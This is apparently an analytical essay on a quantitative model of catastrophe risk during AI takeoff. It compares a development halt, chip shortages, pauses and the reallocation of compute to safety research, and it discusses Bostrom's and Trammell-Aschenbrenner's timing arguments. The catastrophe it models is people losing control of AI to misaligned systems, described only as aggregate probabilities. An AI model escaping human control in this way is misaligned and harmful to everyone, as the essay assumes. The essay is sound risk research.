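Here *x* × *K* is the compute used for capability research, and ε sets how much that compute speeds up progress. Gan uses ε = 1/2, the same square-root rule as in the earlier estimates. The term φ(*F*) represents the speedup from using AI to improve AI. On the same chips, research with the final model is ten times as fast as with the first. More compute and better models together make progress 28 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A lab at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability range and 3 months for the second.

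Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*. If the lab gives safety its usual 5 percent of compute, *S* grows by a constant amount each month, called *a* below. The danger in any month depends on both capability and knowledge:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets, *h*(*F*), is state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates until the model is withdrawn. The second term is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A lab that takes twice as long over the same advance faces twice the state hazard and the same step hazard, unless it learns more about safety in the meantime.

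The distinction between state risks and step risks comes from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, since the total risk grows with every year that humanity stays vulnerable. Its example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence, a single dangerous event. Gan instead divides the step into many small advances, each with its own danger.

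The last factor, e^(−*S*), represents the protection from safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both kinds of hazard, for the current model and for every later one. A catastrophe means that people irreversibly lose control of AI, and its probability is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period.

### Where the inputs come from

Every important number in the model is a judgment or an assumption:

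| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk under a strict safety regime | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption, in line with past growth |
| Effect of compute on research speed (ε) | 1/2 | Gan's assumption |
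| State hazard's share of the danger at full speed | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the danger in the second half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |

AI Futures Project offers its three figures "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 percent.

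The most important number here is *a*, the amount that a month of safety research adds to *S*. Nobody has measured it, so Gan worked backwards from the 40 percent risk. In AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is running and the government caps it. Gan represents this as a 12-month halt in development at the start of takeoff, during which compute stays constant and safety research continues at its usual share. Development then follows its normal path, a year late. The halt leaves a 40 percent risk if *a* is 0.0861, which means that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and eight months remove half.

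### A year in which development stops

The total hazard with such a halt is

H = h × (1 − e^(−12a)) / a + 1.386 × e^(−12a)

The first part is the danger during the halt, when the lab keeps using its current model. That model's hazard, *h*, starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn. The second part is the danger after the halt. At full speed the total would be 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent risk, but the knowledge gained during the halt scales it down.

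| Learning during the halt | Danger during the halt | Danger afterwards | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (a = 0.0861) | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
| Half of normal | 0.022 | 0.827 | 57% |
| None | 0.028 | 1.386 | 76% |

The 40 percent in the first row is an input to the calculation, not a finding. The other two rows show how much of the benefit comes from learning. A year in which nobody learns anything makes the outcome slightly worse, because the world has lived with the first model for 12 more months.

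Waiting at the start of takeoff adds little risk because the model is still weak. At full speed, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. An early halt therefore lowers the risk as long as researchers learn at more than about 2 percent of their normal rate. A late halt helps much less, and Gan finds that from about month 16, even learning at the normal rate doesn't offset the risk of another month with the model the lab has by then.

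### A year in which chips stop arriving

In a chip shortage, labs keep developing AI with the chips they have, but more slowly. Gan doesn't consider this case, so the results below are new calculations using Gan's equations.

Suppose that a lab's compute stops growing on the first day of takeoff and never grows again. To find how long takeoff lasts, count the research that the lab's starting chips support in one month as one unit. The boost from better models depends only on the capability reached, so it is the same with or without a shortage. With growing compute, the lab gets through more units each month, and by month 18 it has completed

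(2.83 − 1) / 0.0578 = 31.7 units

The 2.83 is the square root of the eightfold growth in compute over 18 months, and 0.0578 is the monthly growth rate of research speed. With frozen compute, the lab completes one unit of research a month, so takeoff lasts 31.7 months instead of 18.

The effect on the risk depends on how much safety researchers learn in the additional 13.7 months. If they keep learning at the normal monthly rate, the lab reaches every capability level with extra safety knowledge, and the risk falls from 75 to about 63 percent. If safety research slows exactly as much as capability research, the lab reaches each level with no extra safety knowledge, and the risk rises to about 91 percent.

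In the simple ratio of speeds we started with, slowing both kinds of research equally didn't change the risk. It does raise the risk once we include state hazard, the danger from models in use. A lab with an eighth of its planned chips takes 2.8 times as long to make the last and most dangerous advances, and total state hazard becomes 2.5 times as large. The risk would stay at 75 percent if all the danger came from steps, but would rise to 97 percent if it all came from state hazard.

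Shorter and later shortages have quite different effects:

| Compute stops growing | Length of takeoff | Risk if safety learning keeps its monthly rate | Risk if each level arrives with no extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| For the first year | 25.1 months | 63% | 81% |
| For the whole of takeoff | 31.7 months | 63% | 91% |
| From month 12 onwards | 19.2 months | 77% | 79% |

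A one-year shortage delays the end of takeoff by about seven months, close to the half-year that seemed most plausible for a shortage starting today. It also lowers the risk about as much as a permanent freeze. The freeze gives researchers more time to learn, but the lab uses very capable models for much of that time, and the added risk nearly cancels the benefit of the extra learning.

A shortage that begins in month 12 adds only about five weeks, all of them when AI is already highly capable. It raises the risk slightly even if safety researchers keep learning at full speed. This conflicts with the idea that time late in takeoff is worth the most. The extra weeks may well be valuable to researchers, but in Gan's model they are dangerous for everyone else because the shortage doesn't take any models out of use.

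An earlier shortage looks better. If it ends before takeoff begins, delays the start by six months, and leaves the lab with half the chips it would have had, takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18. The risk is 66 percent if researchers learn nothing in the six months before takeoff that applies to later models, and 47 percent if they learn as much as in any six months of takeoff. The lower figure is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that what researchers learn from today's models applies fully to much stronger ones.

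In these results, freezing compute throughout takeoff lowers the risk only if safety researchers learn at more than about 85 percent of their normal monthly rate. If a war held them to 70 percent of normal, as in the earlier example of staff moving to defence work, and the disruption lasted the whole period, the risk would be about 85 percent.

### Why a pause buys more

Unlike a chip shortage, a pause in capability research leaves a lab with spare chips. If Gan's lab pauses that research for a year while deliveries continue, its compute quadruples. It can then follow its original path, exactly a year late, using one eighth of its compute instead of the usual half, which frees three eighths for safety research or customers. If deliveries stop for a year instead, the lab has the same chips as before and still needs half of them to continue at its old pace.

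The extra months also come at different times. During a pause, the lab does all its learning while its model is weak, before it builds anything more dangerous. During a shortage, it keeps building more capable models as it learns, so some of the knowledge comes too late to protect against the capability levels it has already passed.

The table compares ways to spend the first year of takeoff. The second and third rows are new calculations, and the last two are Gan's.

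| First year of takeoff | Delay to the end of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| No new chips, research continues | 7 months | 63% |
| No capability research, then back to its usual half of a larger chip stock | 5 months | 52% |
| No capability research, then the original path a year late | 12 months | 40% |
| The same, but safety research gets the idle research chips for the year | 12 months | 15% |

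The third row is the most useful one to compare with a shortage. The lab in that row doesn't give safety a larger share of its compute, and it makes up much of the lost time because its chip stock has grown. It still ends up safer than the lab in the second row, and its delay is shorter.

Compute growth helps a little even if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that, in that case, a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 70 percent, because the lab gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Without compute growth, the same pause would raise the risk to 76 percent.

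A lab willing to give up more can do much better than any of these. Gan estimates that the risk would be 2 percent if the lab put all its compute into safety for a year, and after that all the compute it didn't need to follow its original path. Its customers would get nothing for 30 months. Few companies would survive that, so the figure mainly shows how much moving chips to safety lowers the risk in the model.

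Rules that slow a lab down while protecting safety research also reduce risk more than a shortage of similar length. AI Futures Project's minimum shares would leave only a small part of a lab's compute for capability research. Gan sets that part at 7.7 percent, which lengthens takeoff to 30 months, almost as long as under a permanent freeze. But the rule also raises the share of compute for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, and the risk falls to about 16 percent instead of 63 percent.

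Moving chips to safety can reduce the risk more than a shortage does, even without any delay. In the companion paper on dividing compute, Gan considers a lab that takes extra safety compute from its customers and leaves capability research alone. If the lab withholds about two months' worth of the services customers would normally receive during takeoff, and spends most of the extra safety compute early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent.

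A shortage and a pause can happen together. If a lab without new chips also stopped capability research and moved the idle chips to safety research for a year, the model would again give a risk of 15 percent. Most of the added safety would come from the lab's decision, which it could have made with a full supply of chips.

### How sturdy the results are

The 63 percent relies heavily on a convenient assumption in Gan's main model, that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety and not on the amount. Under this assumption, a lab with a thousand chips learns as fast as one with a million if both give 5 percent to safety. A freeze therefore doesn't slow safety research, which accounts for most of the gain.

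Gan also tests a version in which the half of learning that needs dedicated compute grows with the amount of safety compute. In this version, a freeze for the whole of takeoff raises the risk from 75 to about 79 percent. A one-year freeze lowers it from 75 to only 72 percent.

The main version suits today's alignment research, which depends mostly on people. During takeoff, AI agents would probably do much of the work, so the version that counts chips seems more accurate. The benefit of a freeze during takeoff is therefore probably much smaller than 12 percentage points and may not exist.

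The result is almost as sensitive to AI Futures Project's guess about how much risk would remain under its safety regime. If that figure is 60 percent instead of 40, Gan's method implies that safety research is less productive. A permanent freeze would then raise the risk to about 81 percent, even with learning at its normal monthly rate. The freeze switches from lowering the risk to raising it when the figure reaches about 53 percent, which is 13 points above the 40 percent that AI Futures Project offered as an illustration.

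The 75 percent figure matters less, because a lower one produces the same pattern. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, and safety research reducing hazard in the same proportion, a permanent freeze would lower the risk to 19 percent if researchers learned as much per month as usual, and raise it to 40 percent if they gained no extra knowledge at each level.

The delay from the shortage, on the other hand, depends heavily on how long takeoff would have lasted without it. If takeoff would take 36 months at full speed, compute would normally grow 64-fold in that time, and much of the lab's progress would depend on that growth. A permanent freeze would then stretch takeoff to about ten years. No chip shortage is likely to last that long, so the calculation is mostly a reason not to read much into the 31.7 months.

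Safety knowledge may also lose value as models change. Gan considers a case in which half of the knowledge from the start of takeoff is still useful at the end. A one-year pause at the start, with the idle chips used for safety work, then lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. The same loss of value would reduce the benefit of a shortage, which also depends on early lessons still applying to later systems.

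### What the model leaves out about rivals

Gan's model has only one lab and represents competition as a fixed limit on how far that lab may fall behind schedule. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the competition itself. They find that the risk depends on market structure and resource scarcity as well as technical difficulty, because these affect how companies choose between speed and safety. A hardware shortage changes both market structure and resource scarcity.

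In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and gets about 81 percent of its early progress from the leader, through methods that leak or spread. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes the 12 months assumed earlier to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. A war that cut off the leader's chips while the follower kept its own supply would bring the two countries closer to equal compute and shorten the catch-up time.

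Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of catastrophe but raises the global chance. The cap delays the leader late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability and run its own dangerous systems. A hardware shortage that hit only the leader could have the same effect.

If the shortage hit both countries equally, it would have one advantage over an agreed pause. During a pause, each country's compute keeps growing, so either could restart in secret and advance faster than before. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than 6 after two years of pause. If compute stopped growing on both sides, that time would shrink much more slowly, if at all, and each government would have longer to notice a breach and respond. This advantage would probably matter less if the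 two countries were at war.

### When slowing down adds risk

The idea that delay can itself be dangerous has a longer history in growth economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that treat standing still as perfectly safe. They argue that if a dangerous technology already exists, progress can lower risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is therefore usually above zero and may be high.

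In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) stress that faster progress means less time at each level of technology. They conclude that faster progress usually adds to total risk only if policy fails badly or if speed is dangerous in itself. Gan uses the same accounting. In the 91 percent case, for example, the lab goes through the same steps and spends longer at each level without gaining anything from it.

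Their argument applies only partly to a chip shortage. It concerns changes in growth across the whole economy, whereas a shortage might slow AI capabilities more than alignment research. But a war over Taiwan would also make the world poorer, and they argue that poorer societies spend less on safety.

Speed might also be more dangerous than Gan assumes. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the case where hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth makes each step riskier, which limits how fast it is safe to go, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

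The case for a shortage would improve somewhat if going twice as fast over the same advance doubled its step hazard. A permanent freeze would then leave a risk of about 57 percent instead of 63 with normal monthly learning, and 87 instead of 91 with no extra knowledge at each level. A slower climb is safer under this assumption, but not by enough to make up for a lack of learning.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

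Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should want to wait. In the simplest version, they have 40 years left to live on average, and a safe superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. Waiting lowers the risk of disaster, but about 2.5 percent of people die each year in the meantime. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

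where *p* is the risk of launching now, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 75 percent, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 years |
| 10% | 13 years |
| 50% | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when research makes steady but moderate progress, because very fast research soon gives people most of the benefit and very slow research leaves little to wait for. Bostrom also considers factors such as how much people care about the distant future and how good life would be afterwards, which change the length of the wait but not this pattern.

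In a more detailed version, safety research progresses at a moderate pace until a lab has a system capable of general, human-level work. Researchers can then study that system directly, and Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. Under many of the assumptions tried, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach that point without delay, or even sooner than planned, and then pause for a few months or years.

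A chip shortage in the next few years would do roughly the opposite, slowing the approach to the final system, when Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress. It could easily end before that system existed. Gan's model gives less reason to wait for a late pause, because its figures suggest that pausing at all matters far more than the exact date. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time for a one-year pause moves from the start to month 9. Pausing then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

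Bostrom also lists ways pauses can backfire, and several apply to a war. Work could move from civilian labs to the military, which is less open and may do less competent alignment research. A recession could make countries more hostile to each other. Bostrom finds a pause more attractive than most when a leading company uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up and needs no new enforcement system. A shortage doesn't need one either, but the company can't choose when the shortage starts.

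Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says an analysis aimed at reducing existential risk, which would count future generations, is still missing.

Even on Bostrom's narrow terms, however, a useful delay of seven months would do little harm. At a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, about 1.5 percent of the people who would otherwise have lived to see the end of takeoff would die before it. If a one-year shortage lowered the risk from 75 to 63 percent, an average person's chance of living to see a safe outcome would rise from 25 to about 37 percent. If the shortage brought no extra safety knowledge at each level, that chance would fall to 19 percent, and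 ordinary deaths would account for almost none of the drop.
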